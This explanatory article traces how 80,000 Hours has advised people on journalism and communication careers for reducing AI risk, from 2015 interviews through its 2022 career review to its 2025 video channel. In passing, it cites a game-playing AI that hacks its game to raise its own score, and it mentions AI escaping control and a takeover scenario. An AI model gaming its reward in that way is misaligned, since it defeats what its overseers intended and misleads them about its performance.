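# 80,000 Hours' advice on journalism and communication careers for reducing AI risk

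## How 80,000 Hours compares careers, and its first view of journalism (2011 to 2019)

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. It regards an AI-related catastrophe as the most pressing problem that many of its readers could work on, and now concentrates on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Most of its advice on AI steers people towards research and policy. Its view of journalism has been less settled because of how it compares careers.

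Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry. It came out of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate. From around 2015 it favoured direct work on problems instead, especially research, advocacy and policy. Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024. 80,000 Hours reported that in April 2025 it left the Effective Ventures group, which had housed it, and set up as two UK entities with their own boards.

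80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations at about £45 million by January 2026. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. An anonymous donor, the next largest, gave between £1 million and £2 million. The board page of 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists five directors, one of whom works at Coefficient Giving on AI governance, a field that 80,000 Hours ranks among its top careers.

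### From a problem to a career

80,000 Hours looks at problems first, then jobs. It compares problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how solvable the problem is) and neglectedness (how little attention it gets). Neglectedness matters because an extra person usually achieves more where few people are already working. 80,000 Hours then asks what holds back progress on each problem. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) concluded that its chosen areas lacked people with the right skills more than they lacked funding. So it looks for careers that supply those people, and ranks them by expected impact.

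The ranking leaves out personal fit, which often matters more than anything in it. Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a career compared with others who might take it. On an older version of its career reviews page, 80,000 Hours ranked paths as if the reader would be equally suited to all of them, and warned that the best openings in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most openings in a higher-ranked one. It also told people early in their careers to build career capital first, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise a person's later impact.

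All this rests on the idea of counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. For a journalist, that depends on what readers would have read instead. 80,000 Hours also judges itself this way, by counting "plan changes", cases where someone made a major career decision that they say they might not have made otherwise. It had tracked 604 by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true figure was nearer 2,000.

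In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, Arden, the organisation's website director, described a ranking process that relies on judgement rather than a formula. Surveys and internal discussion inform the final decision, and the director's own views have outsized influence. Earlier versions of the site scored problems numerically, but the staff dropped the scores because they suggested more precision than anyone had. Arden also treated the previous list as the starting point for the next, which gives some advantage to whatever is already on it.

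80,000 Hours also marks down careers that most people can't follow, or does not write about them at all, and this bears directly on journalism. Arden's examples were becoming a public intellectual and, at the extreme, becoming president of the United States. Arden agreed that running for president might be worthwhile for somebody, but an article about it would take up space on the site and readers' attention, which Arden preferred to give to careers whose endpoint "a healthy handful of readers" could reach. In an undated thread about a later version of the list, 80,000 Hours apparently set the minimum at 30 people.

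The condition can change which career is better to recommend. Suppose there are three columnist jobs, each worth ten units of good, and a hundred policy jobs, each worth two. A columnist does five times as much good as a policy official, but advice that fills every columnist job adds at most 30 units, while advice that fills every policy job adds up to 200. Readers who train as columnists and don't get a job may also have lost years. The condition makes sense for an organisation with many readers, but it is a poor guide for someone who has already been offered a column.

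### Three journalists in 2015

In September 2015, 80,000 Hours published *What do journalists say about journalism as a high-impact career?*, based on interviews with Dylan Matthews of Vox, Derek Thompson of *The Atlantic* and the freelancer Shaun Raviv. All three had written in support of causes that 80,000 Hours considered important, such as effective giving and open borders. It asked them what concrete good their articles had done.

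Matthews gave two examples from his own work, but warned that cause and effect are never certain in journalism. He had profiled Stanley Fischer, then governor of the Bank of Israel, when few people were discussing him as a future head of the US Federal Reserve. Fischer later became its deputy chair, and Matthews thought the profile had slightly improved his standing in Washington. Matthews had also exposed the dissertation of a Heritage Foundation fellow who argued that Hispanics were genetically less intelligent than whites. The fellow, who had co-written a widely cited report against immigration reform, left the think tank within a week, and citations of the report fell.

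Thompson's essay on where to give his own money reportedly led to significant extra donations to the Against Malaria Foundation. Raviv estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 people read his article on open borders, and he believed it had sent at most a few thousand of them to a website on the subject. His father was the only person whose views he was sure it had changed.

This evidence is thin, since the writers were reporting on themselves, 80,000 Hours had picked them because they already wrote about such causes, and none of the examples concerned AI. Raviv's answer is perhaps the most useful because it gives both the size of the readership (tens of thousands) and the number of confirmed changes of mind (one).

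Thompson was also the most doubtful about the profession. He believed that some journalism does immense good and that the world would be more corrupt without it, but he thought most published work was entertainment and, by the standard of the greatest good, "perfectly useless". He wrote because he loved writing, and gave part of his earnings to malaria charities, an approach close to earning to give.

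80,000 Hours drew two pieces of practical advice from the interviews. The first was to write about neglected topics. Matthews had argued that opinions are easier to move where little has been written, as on global health, animal welfare or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The argument is reasonable, but both of his own success stories concerned economic appointments and immigration, which reporters cover heavily. The second was to judge personal fit by how much one can write in a day. Matthews spoke of regularly writing several thousand words, and told beginners to start a blog and post every weekday. Anyone can try this before giving up another career. It is a good indicator of whether a person could hold the job, but a very poor one of whether the articles would help anyone.

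### The ten priority paths of 2018

Three years later the organisation gathered its main conclusions in 80,000 Hours' *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018), which it announced on 30 September. It recommended five broad categories of work: research, government and policy, effective nonprofits, applying "an unusual strength to a needed niche", and otherwise earning to give. It then picked out ten priority paths, its short list of careers where the right person could do an especially large amount of good:

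1. AI policy and strategy
2. Technical research on AI safety
3. Making grants in the most pressing problem areas
4. Jobs at effective altruist organisations
5. Running operations at organisations that work on global catastrophic risks or effective altruism
6. Research into which global problems matter most
7. Research and strategy on biological risks
8. Specialist knowledge of China
9. Quantitative trading, as a way of earning to give
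10. Studying the psychology of decision-making and putting the findings to use

None of the ten paths is a communication role. A press officer at an effective altruist organisation would come under the fourth path, and a gifted writer might count as having an unusual strength, but neither is a recommendation to become a journalist. Competition alone cannot explain the omission, because 80,000 Hours called all ten paths "extremely competitive" and still urged readers to test their fit for them. It gave a fuller explanation five months later, when it interviewed someone who had just got the kind of job the list left out.

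### Kelsey Piper and Future Perfect

Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, opened on 15 October 2018. Matthews, the 2015 interviewee, founded it, and Kelsey Piper joined as a staff writer. *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), published in February 2019, is a long podcast interview with her by Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours.

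The Rockefeller Foundation had funded Future Perfect with a one-year grant. It did not pay by the article, set no targets for page views and gave little editorial direction, and Vox disclosed the funding on every piece. Piper thought this protected the section from the usual pressure to cover politics, which attracts far more readers. But she said she still watched the traffic figures, and knowing that a write-up of a development study might reach only 2,000 people pushed her towards other subjects. The grant was also up for review after a year, though 80,000 Hours later noted that Future Perfect had found separate sources of funding.

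Piper sent her editor about three ideas on most days and published about four articles a week. The median article drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers, and 100,000 was a very good result. Vox paid her $65,000 a year. When Wiblin wondered about the value of such a grant, she guessed that it bought "hundreds of views for a dollar". Her other figures imply a lower number. Two hundred articles a year at the median readership would get three to four million views, or roughly 45 to 60 per dollar of her salary alone. A few viral pieces would raise the average, but it would have to reach about 65,000 views an article to give even 200 per dollar. A view costs little by either estimate, but it is much harder to say what a view achieves.

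Her main example was a long article on the case for treating AI as a threat to humanity. Her editor began by writing down ten questions an intelligent outsider would ask, such as why people could not just turn the system off. She spent several weeks writing the article and several more revising it. She started from failures anyone could already see, such as a game-playing program that hacks the game to give itself a high score, and asked what would follow if far more powerful systems failed in the same way. She avoided relying on the "hard takeoff" scenario, in which AI capabilities leap ahead suddenly, because many readers find it hard to accept. Matthews, until then a public sceptic, said he had changed his mind, though Piper thought they had never disagreed as much as it seemed.

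Wiblin pressed Piper on how informing the public lowers the risk, and she talked more about recruitment than about voters. Someone thinking of working on AI safety will tell family and friends, who may have read about the subject and think it important, or may take it for a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". Their reaction matters, and coverage can make the choice respectable. This fits 80,000 Hours' belief that skilled people were the scarce resource, since journalism could then help fill the priority paths. The mechanism is plausible but unproven. Piper had no cases of people who had entered the field because of her articles, said the effect was very hard to quantify, and did not know how much more there was to gain once readers had the general idea.

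Wiblin raised a common worry among effective altruists, that complicated ideas lose their substance when simplified for a wide audience. Piper agreed that a single 2,000-word article rarely changes anyone's understanding of a complicated idea for long, though it can interest people enough to read further, and many articles over time may do more. Wiblin asked whether Vox might run half as many pieces at twice the length. She doubted it, because Vox thought it had to publish often to hold its audience. He also asked about the risk that alarm about AI could speed up a race to build it. Her answer was to write about the subject in as "un-sexy" a way as possible and to stress that careless development would benefit nobody, including the developers.

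The firmest advice for people considering Piper's path was in the episode's show notes, which recommended specialising in an important topic and keeping open the option of moving into journalism if a great opportunity appeared. Piper was less firm. She said that a deep understanding of the subject would ideally come first and could set a candidate apart, but that this was hard for people just out of university. Her own background was a personal blog, a student effective altruism group and a writing job at a technology company. She described journalism as fiercely competitive, and said most people who could do it well would earn twice as much elsewhere. She knew more effective altruists who had succeeded by placing freelance articles than by becoming staff journalists.

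Wiblin said in the interview that 80,000 Hours saw "a lot of potential to do good through journalism" but had been "a bit reluctant to recommend" it because the industry was shrinking. He thought the number of journalists had roughly halved in 10 or 15 years.

The best defence of specialising first comes at the end of the episode, when Wiblin talks with two colleagues, Michelle Hutchinson and Keiran Harris. Hutchinson had assumed that people should enter journalism young and as generalists, but she now wondered about someone with a PhD and some years in policy moving to a specialist post. Wiblin thought an expert would probably write something better than what readers would otherwise find, which is far from obvious for a new graduate. Harris objected that the jobs barely existed. As far as he knew, Future Perfect was the only place doing this work, and it had two writers with a third about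 to start. Hutchinson replied that an outlet might create a section around someone already known to be interested. She was happy to suggest that people try writing a few posts over a few days, but hesitant to suggest a whole blog.

Harris also feared that AI safety would become a partisan issue in the United States, as nuclear weapons policy had, if only a left-leaning outlet covered it. In response, Wiblin made the most enthusiastic comment about journalism in the discussion, saying he would be surprised if becoming the first outspoken conservative to write about existential risk were not one of the best few options for someone who had the chance.

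Harris then asked whether the interview should change how strongly they recommended the career. Hutchinson understood the daily work better but still had no strong sense of how valuable journalism was in general, or how much its value depended on the particular job. Wiblin thought Piper's job was better than most in the industry, with more editorial freedom. If donors paid for more positions like it, he said, journalism could be a better path than he had guessed, and people who prepared for it but didn't get in would still be well placed for research or building the effective altruism movement.

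## From a side option to full guidance (2020 to 2024)

Journalism first appeared on an 80,000 Hours list in June 2020. Arden Koehler's *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* (2020) listed careers that might improve the long-term future but fell outside the ten priority paths. 80,000 Hours had asked six advisers which paths more people in effective altruism should explore, and which ones people, including 80,000 Hours, undervalued. Staff presumed that an idea was worth including if it came up twice, then briefly looked into each one. In August, 80,000 Hours republished the list on its own site as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020).

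The list had separate entries for public intellectuals and journalists. Koehler thought public intellectuals could do an extremely large amount of good, but put them among the careers that 80,000 Hours could not recommend widely, because these careers had room for few people, were particularly risky, or both. Success was probably even harder than in academia, since it often required an academic reputation, a talent for communication and years of building a public profile. Koehler suggested starting in academia anyway, and trying out ideas on a small scale through a blog, magazine or podcast.

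The entry on journalism was similar. Formats such as long articles, books, podcasts and documentaries seemed best for explaining complex ideas, but work on them was also the hardest to get. A journalist could also easily make things worse by directing people's attention to the wrong things. Koehler expected journalism to suit few people.

In a third entry, which was directly about AI, Koehler suggested that non-technical staff at leading AI companies might shift the field's culture by talking publicly about their employer's safety work, but warned that some of these roles could have only a "veneer" of contributing to safety.

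### Ezra Klein on what gets covered

Ezra Klein, the next prominent journalist on the podcast, approached 80,000 Hours himself. He had co-founded Vox, helped to start Future Perfect there, and just moved to *The New York Times* as a columnist. He had been thinking about how effective altruism should influence media coverage. Wiblin and Harris (2021) published the conversation that March as *Ezra Klein on aligning journalism, politics, and what matters most*.

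Klein thought the hardest thing in journalism was to keep your own sense of what is important when the rest of the industry is focused on something else. Editors choose stories based on importance, reader interest and habit. Tax policy gets steady coverage because congressional committees, think tanks and lobbyists work on it all year and supply reporters with material. Klein was sure that AI would matter more than marginal tax changes over the next 10 or 15 years, but in 2021 it had few such groups working on it, and few reporters knew the subject. He thought editors would respond to competition rather than to being told their priorities were wrong, so he wanted donors to fund dedicated sections inside large outlets, with their own editors and writers, and to accept that a reporter they funded might conclude that people overstate AI risk.

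Klein was less worried about finding readers. If journalists can't interest an audience in something important, he said, "that is always your failure and it is never the audience's failure". He thought it was easy to interest readers in existential risk from AI, and that the subject already got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next 20 years. This was his impression as an editor, and he gave no figures for it, but it matters to anyone choosing topics by neglectedness. In his view, the neglected AI stories in 2021 were about jobs, inequality and regulation, and another article on whether superintelligent computers would kill everyone would add less.

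Klein also doubted that more attention always helps. He had repeatedly seen issues enter public debate with plenty of room for agreement and then become partisan fights. He thought activists often make the mistake of seeking as much attention as possible, when Congress can pass some things only if few people notice. His example was the 2015 overhaul of No Child Left Behind, a bitterly contested education law, which two senators from opposite parties handled quietly. Harris had feared in 2019 that left-leaning coverage would make AI safety partisan. Klein's account is more troubling for journalists, because he thought prominence itself could polarise an issue, whoever wrote about it.

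### The journalism career review

80,000 Hours still had little advice for readers who wanted to act on any of this. *Journalism* (Koehler, October 2021) recommended the career only to people who kept other options open, because the industry was shrinking. 80,000 Hours published full guidance in September 2022 in a career review, also titled *Journalism*, by Cody Fenwick, who had worked in the industry. It updated the review in April 2023.

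80,000 Hours labels the review "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", meaning that journalism will be the best option for some people if they are especially well suited to it. It describes the investigation behind the review as medium-depth.

Fenwick set out several ways for journalists to do good. Their coverage can help good policies pass or bad ones fail, expose dangerous people in public life, and prompt readers to take a specific step, such as donating or changing career. It can also spread better values and habits of reasoning, bring new topics into public debate, and help social movements, sometimes by criticising them. Fenwick hoped journalists would give more coverage to five threats: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the decline of liberal democracy. 80,000 Hours particularly wanted some readers to become credible science and technology reporters.

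But Fenwick also thought that much of journalism probably has minimal impact, because outlets duplicate one another's work and race to be first with news that readers could just as well learn a day later. The advice is therefore to choose stories by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, the tests 80,000 Hours uses for problems. When everyone is already covering a story, reporters can look for a neglected angle, since the angle usually decides the headline, and far more people see the headline than read the article. New reporters rarely have this freedom because editors assign their stories, but they can earn some of it by becoming the newsroom's specialist on a subject.

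For the size of an audience the review relied on Piper's figures from 2019, a median of 15,000 to 20,000 readers a story. That is one writer's estimate for one outlet, and Fenwick warned that other publications vary widely. The pay and job figures came from the US government and have changed since:

| US journalists | In the review | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay | $48,370 (2021) | $62,200 (May 2025) |
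| Number of jobs | 47,100 (2021) | 49,300 (2024) |
| Projected change over about ten years | −9% (to 2031) | −5.9% (2025 to 2035) |
| Openings a year | 4,900 | 3,400 |

The latest pay figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is a median of $50,980 for all US occupations. The newest projection is also the Bureau's, republished by Wagedex, a private pay-data site. Pay is therefore better than the review suggests, but openings are scarcer. Pay also varies widely among journalists. According to the Bureau's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, the median at newspapers in 2024 was $46,640, while the best-paid tenth of journalists earned more than $162,430.

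Fenwick gave the possible harms almost as much room as the benefits. Outlets that depend on advertising and subscriptions reward drama and partisanship, and even careful reporting can spread a mistake, provoke a backlash or push policymakers to overcorrect. One example was open borders, a cause 80,000 Hours had singled out in 2015 when it interviewed Raviv about his article on the subject. By 2022 anti-immigration critics were using "open borders" as a term of abuse, and Fenwick thought advocates of open borders might have created more backlash than support.

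Fenwick raised the harm most closely related to AI only as a hypothetical, with no evidence that it had happened and no estimate of how likely it was. Some people who worry about AI fear that articles about its impressive abilities could help set off an arms race. The risk presumably depends on the angle, since a story about how a system fails gives a rival less reason to hurry than one about what it can do. Piper had already tried to write about AI from the less risky angle.

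80,000 Hours told readers with technical skills relevant to a pressing problem that they probably had better options outside journalism. This is a judgement about counterfactual impact. A newsroom can find another capable writer more easily than a safety team can find another capable researcher. 80,000 Hours did not quantify the comparison, and it could go the other way for a mediocre researcher who writes very well.

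### Two cases

The review's main evidence is a list of articles that seem to have changed something. Fenwick struggled to find systematic studies of journalism's impact and cited only one, a Gates Foundation-funded white paper on the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. A list of successes cannot show how often journalism succeeds, and none of the listed articles concerned AI. Still, the individual cases are informative about counterfactual impact, and Fenwick openly questioned several of them.

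Zeynep Tufekci, a programmer and sociologist by training, argued in *The New York Times* that health authorities were wrong to tell the public not to wear masks. Her article appeared on 17 March 2020, according to UNC SILS's *Zeynep Tufekci advocates mask wearing in open letter to U.S. Governors*. In April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice. Michael Basso, a senior scientist there, called her criticism the "tipping point". His account is unusually good evidence of her influence because it comes from inside the agency.

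Basso had already been pushing for masks internally, so the CDC might have made the same decision without Tufekci. Fenwick wondered whether she had brought the decision forward by only a few days or weeks. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Zeynep Tufekci on the Sociology of The Moment*, medical professionals privately thanked her afterwards, which suggests that many experts agreed with her but were keeping quiet. She had also expected the article to end her public writing career, as Elizabeth Leland reported in a profile for her university's alumni site. If people with the right credentials were unwilling to take that risk, someone else was less likely to speak up in her place. She probably sped up a change that was coming anyway, and early in a pandemic even a couple of weeks could matter a great deal.

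The Scott Pruitt case is almost the reverse. Reporters exposed how Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had spent public money on himself. He resigned, complaining in his resignation letter of "unrelenting attacks". The link between the coverage and his resignation is hard to dispute. But his successor held similar views, so environmental policy may have changed very little. The coverage was a clear success if measured by resignations, but might score near zero if measured by its effect on pollution.

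Tufekci's case is also awkward as an argument for entering journalism, because she came to the subject from outside the profession. Elizabeth Warren, another of Fenwick's examples, was a law professor when she wrote a 2007 magazine article proposing a federal agency to regulate financial products. Both cases support the advice in the Piper episode to build expertise first and write when the opportunity comes.

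### Communication as a skill

In 2023, 80,000 Hours widened its advice from a single profession to communication, a skill that people can use in many professions. Its page on the skill, titled *Communicating ideas* in the organisation's audio series (Todd and Hilton, 2023), covers journalists, authors, YouTubers, marketing and public relations staff, campaigners, and people who write or organise alongside another job.

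80,000 Hours' *Communicating ideas* bases its case for the skill on scale, neglectedness and the outsized success of a few people. Ideas spread easily and last, so someone who persuades two others to work on a problem may do twice as much good as they would by working on it themselves. This holds only if the recruits are as capable as the person who persuaded them and would not have worked on the problem anyway.

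The neglectedness argument is that nobody makes money by spreading socially important ideas, and that defending an unpopular one is uncomfortable. If Klein was right that readers love stories about AI risk, the argument is weaker for AI than for most subjects. It applies better to less dramatic AI topics, such as how to write a safety standard.

The last argument is that results are very unequal. The best communicators reach millions, while others struggle to persuade a few friends. Todd and Hilton called this a high-risk strategy that may achieve nothing, and noted that fewer than 1% of YouTube channels have more than 100,000 subscribers. Personal fit therefore matters even more in communication than in most careers.

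To help people judge their progress, Todd and Hilton offered what they called "extremely rough" guides to what looks promising after two to four years:

- YouTube videos that often reach 100,000 views, or TikTok videos that often get as many likes
- a podcast with over 1,000 subscribers and about 3,000 downloads for a typical episode
- a newsletter with over 5,000 subscribers
- 10,000 followers on Twitter
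- for people aiming at mainstream media, work in more than two major publications.

These all measure reach. Todd and Hilton themselves advised against simply seeking the largest audience, because a small, influential one can be more valuable. A newsletter that a hundred AI policy officials read every week would miss the benchmark but might well be the better project.

Their advice on content was to learn the craft and build an audience first, on almost any topic, and to bring in more of the important ideas later. They then compared possible messages on four factors:

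1. how much good would follow if the idea spread among this audience
2. how little the audience has already heard of it
3. how much it interests them, or how easily it could get their attention
4. how much it motivates the communicator.

The factors multiply, so a message that scores very low on one can fail even if it scores high on the others. An article saying that AI might be dangerous would score high on importance with almost any audience, but close to zero on novelty with AI researchers. The same researchers might know little about how a particular bill would affect their work.

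### What a readership might be worth

None of this shows how to estimate results from reader numbers. The rough calculation below illustrates what such an estimate would need. It assumes that a journalist publishes four stories a week for 50 weeks, and that each gets 15,000 readers, the bottom of Piper's range. That makes 200 stories and three million reads a year, many of them by the same people. A "result" here is one reader who moves into useful work on AI risk. The middle column assumes that every story is about AI and that none of these people would have moved otherwise. The last column assumes that one story in ten is about AI and that half of these people would have moved anyway.

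| Share of reads that lead to a move | Moves a year, best case | Moves a year, with both discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 0.015 |

In the top row, the journalist does more for the field than almost anyone could by joining it. In the bottom row, with the discounts, recruiting one person takes about 67 years. Nobody has measured which row is right, and doing so would be very difficult. At a rate of one in a million, a writer would in the best case publish about 67 stories for each reader who moved into the field, and might never hear from that reader. Raviv's single confirmed change of mind doesn't show which row is right, since changing your mind is much easier than changing jobs.

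The calculation also leaves out readers whom an article puts off, who would lower the total, and readers with unusual power. One legislator who votes differently might matter more than 30 new recruits. For these reasons, a journalist's choice of subject and audience can matter more than the number of readers, and 80,000 Hours could reasonably call the career promising for some people without ranking it.

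### August 2024

Fenwick continued to recommend journalism with the same qualifications. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Particularly impactful career paths you might have overlooked* listed journalism and becoming a public intellectual among seven options for readers who had looked only at the top of the rankings. 80,000 Hours wrote that becoming a public intellectual could be "a terrific option" for the right person, but still did not recommend it to most readers.

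Four months later, Fenwick announced in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* that AI governance and policy had moved to first place and AI safety technical research had dropped to second. 80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for the change.

Three of the reasons were that experts had become more excited about using technical knowledge to shape policy, that many technically talented people were choosing governance, and that policy jobs inside AI companies had turned out to be influential. Two others concerned room for more people, since the number of governance roles was growing quickly as governments became readier to act, and the field was still less developed than technical research. Another three concerned the limits of technical work. Governance could also address misuse of AI and other dangers besides systems that escape control, it could buy time for safety research,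 and it would be needed to make companies use whatever safety methods researchers found. The last reason was that the AI industry was now pushing back against policies meant to reduce risk, so more people might have to argue for them.

Only the industry's resistance directly increases the need for communicators. If companies lobby against a bill, someone has to explain to legislators and voters what it would do. One example that week was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that had passed both houses of the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature or veto. 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview about it with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group that had worked on the bill. Governments' readiness to act helps communicators less directly, because an article about a policy is more useful when someone is about to decide on it. But Klein's warning applies here too, since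 a bill may become partisan as it becomes well known.

Job growth, however, favored governance, which could take in many more of 80,000 Hours' readers, while American journalism was losing positions. This difference is probably a large part of why journalism's place didn't change, though 80,000 Hours did not discuss journalism in the announcement. A prediction-market question, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024), records the eleven paths on the main list that August. They included information security and AI hardware, which had been on the 2020 list of side options with journalism, but there was still no path for journalists or other public communicators.

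## The 2025 focus on AGI and 80,000 Hours' own media work

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus on helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go safely. It made the same case on its own site in April, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AI had already been its top-ranked problem since 2016, and AI governance had led its career list since August 2024, but the organisation would now do little on anything else.

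The reasons were mostly about timing. Staff thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, though they called this "far from guaranteed". They also saw a window for influencing AGI before laws and norms became fixed. 80,000 Hours described the decision as a bet that might not pay off, and set itself four goals for 2025:

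1. develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them
2. communicate why and how people can help
3. connect its users with useful jobs in the field
4. build an internal culture that moves quickly, automates where it can and adds staff.

The communication goal included contributing to the wider debate about AI through the podcast and a new video programme. 80,000 Hours was therefore taking on some of the work it had described to would-be journalists.

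The website changed most. 80,000 Hours planned to keep its old articles online but expected nearly everything new it published there to relate to AGI. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that by September the web team had added an article on the case for AGI by 2030 and pages on catastrophic misuse of AI and AI-enabled power grabs. The podcast team, which had covered many subjects, began hiring so it could release more about AI. Michelle Hutchinson, who in 2019 had been unsure how valuable journalism was, moved from running the advising team to running the podcast.

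Advisers had already given priority to people interested in AI risk. 80,000 Hours then raised the bar for other applicants, and advisers started approaching promising people themselves. The job board changed less, because listing a job in another field takes little time away from finding AI jobs. In *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*, 80,000 Hours said it would probably list fewer jobs in some non-AI areas and rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which assesses charities.

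### The loss of a general adviser

The main objection in the comments came from a reader called Rocky, who thought the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under a separate name. Rocky argued that newer projects could not quickly replace a careers service that had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in search results and was trusted by people who cared about different causes. Rocky added that if AGI was five years away, the world would also need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work, whether or not they accepted that forecast.

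A survey of effective altruists supports part of this. In 2024, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for anything else. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate AI site and might still create one, but that its existing site did not convey how urgent staff thought the problem was. The staff member also accepted that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, "which might even reduce our impact on AI". The concern about urgency explains why 80,000 Hours would not keep its main site as it was, but not who would advise the people Rocky had in mind, beyond existing groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers and a hope that others would start new ones.

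Another critic objected that 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed an intermediate goal to aim for.

### Short timelines and slow careers

The new strategy also did not fit well with the earlier advice on journalism, which was to specialise first and expect little choice of stories at the start. Someone who began a two-year master's degree in 2025 and then spent three years on a general news desk would start choosing subjects in about 2030, when 80,000 Hours thought AGI might already exist.

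80,000 Hours gave only general advice on this and did not apply it to journalism. It suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own best guess about timelines, and consider work that would have an effect sooner. In May 2026, Todd gave a fuller answer on the podcast. Qureshi (2026), who hosted the episode, summarised his three scenarios, which ran from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and his view that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. A new graduate and a senior official have very different amounts of influence today, so they can reasonably plan for different dates.

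By the same reasoning, a reporter who could move to covering AI next month should probably do so, while a student can prepare for a longer timeline. The student's preparation is useful only if AGI arrives later than 80,000 Hours fears. Forecasts also change too quickly to be a good basis for a five-year plan. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled making a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates.

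AI may change the work of writers well before then. Todd (2025) argued in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that automating part of a job can raise the value of what remains. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per bank branch from 21 to 13, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them. Total teller employment rose for two decades, until online banking replaced much more of their work.

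In communication, Todd expected AI to automate content production, while discernment and an audience's trust became more valuable. He advised people to make "personality-driven content", build a real connection with their audience and work with people who have taste. This favors a columnist with loyal readers over a reporter who mostly rewrites press releases. But it makes the timing problem worse, because a beginner can produce copy at once but may need years to earn trust. Trust may not be enough protection either, because readers might choose a cheaper and easier substitute even if they would prefer a human writer. Todd observed that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but end up playing a recording for those reasons.

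### AI in Context

80,000 Hours itself reached an audience much faster by making videos. It decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme, and Chana Messinger began running it in February 2025. Its YouTube channel, AI in Context, launched on 9 July with Aric Floyd, a former actor, as host. The first long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", retold AI 2027, a forecasting group's scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

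The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video got nearly two million in its first week and, according to Koehler (2026), had passed 10 million by May 2026. The next video, released in October 2025, was about Elon Musk's xAI chatbot, Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler". It passed three million views and won a Webby, an award for online work.

Messinger published the costs and results of both videos in December 2025:

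| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The staff costs are approximate. Messinger assumed that the second video took the same 450 hours as the first, and Floyd gave outside evaluators a lower total of $126,000 for the AI 2027 video. Even so, the videos cost very little per hour of attention.

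The videos compare less favorably with Piper's job at Vox. The AI 2027 video got about 56 views per dollar, roughly what her median articles got per dollar of her salary. Her figure leaves out editors and other costs, but the AI 2027 video was also exceptional, and the MechaHitler video got only about 16 views per dollar. Video does much better on time spent, since an average view of the AI 2027 video lasted about ten minutes, much longer than most people spend on an article.

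The channel also had advantages that a reader starting alone would lack. It hired professional film crews, spent nine to eleven weeks on each video and promoted the first one in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. Messinger thought the choice of subject was probably a major factor, since a BBC video about AI 2027 had also done unusually well.

The programme's stated aims were to cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act. 80,000 Hours had little to report on whether it had done so. Messinger wrote that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior", and that the team wanted viewers to do something but was not sure what. When a commenter asked what the team was evaluating for, she called it the biggest open question and hoped for an answer within a quarter or two. The results 80,000 Hours gave in its March and May 2026 updates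 were view counts, a recommendation from the YouTuber Hank Green and the Webby.

Messinger guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers were less likely to be the people it wanted to reach and were probably less engaged. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. By her estimate, the AI 2027 video was worth between about eleven days and three years of reading at that rate. Messinger thought the cost was acceptable even at the low end, compared with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considered worthwhile.

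80,000 Hours' experience with advertising is a reason to take the low estimate seriously. It had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and sponsorship of YouTubers, and the results had generally met or exceeded its expectations. But an internal analysis in 2025 found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. 80,000 Hours cut its annual marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million and moved effort towards content that people find without paid promotion, starting with video. People who choose to watch a half-hour video may well be more interested than people who see an advertisement, but 80,000 Hours had not yet measured whether they were.

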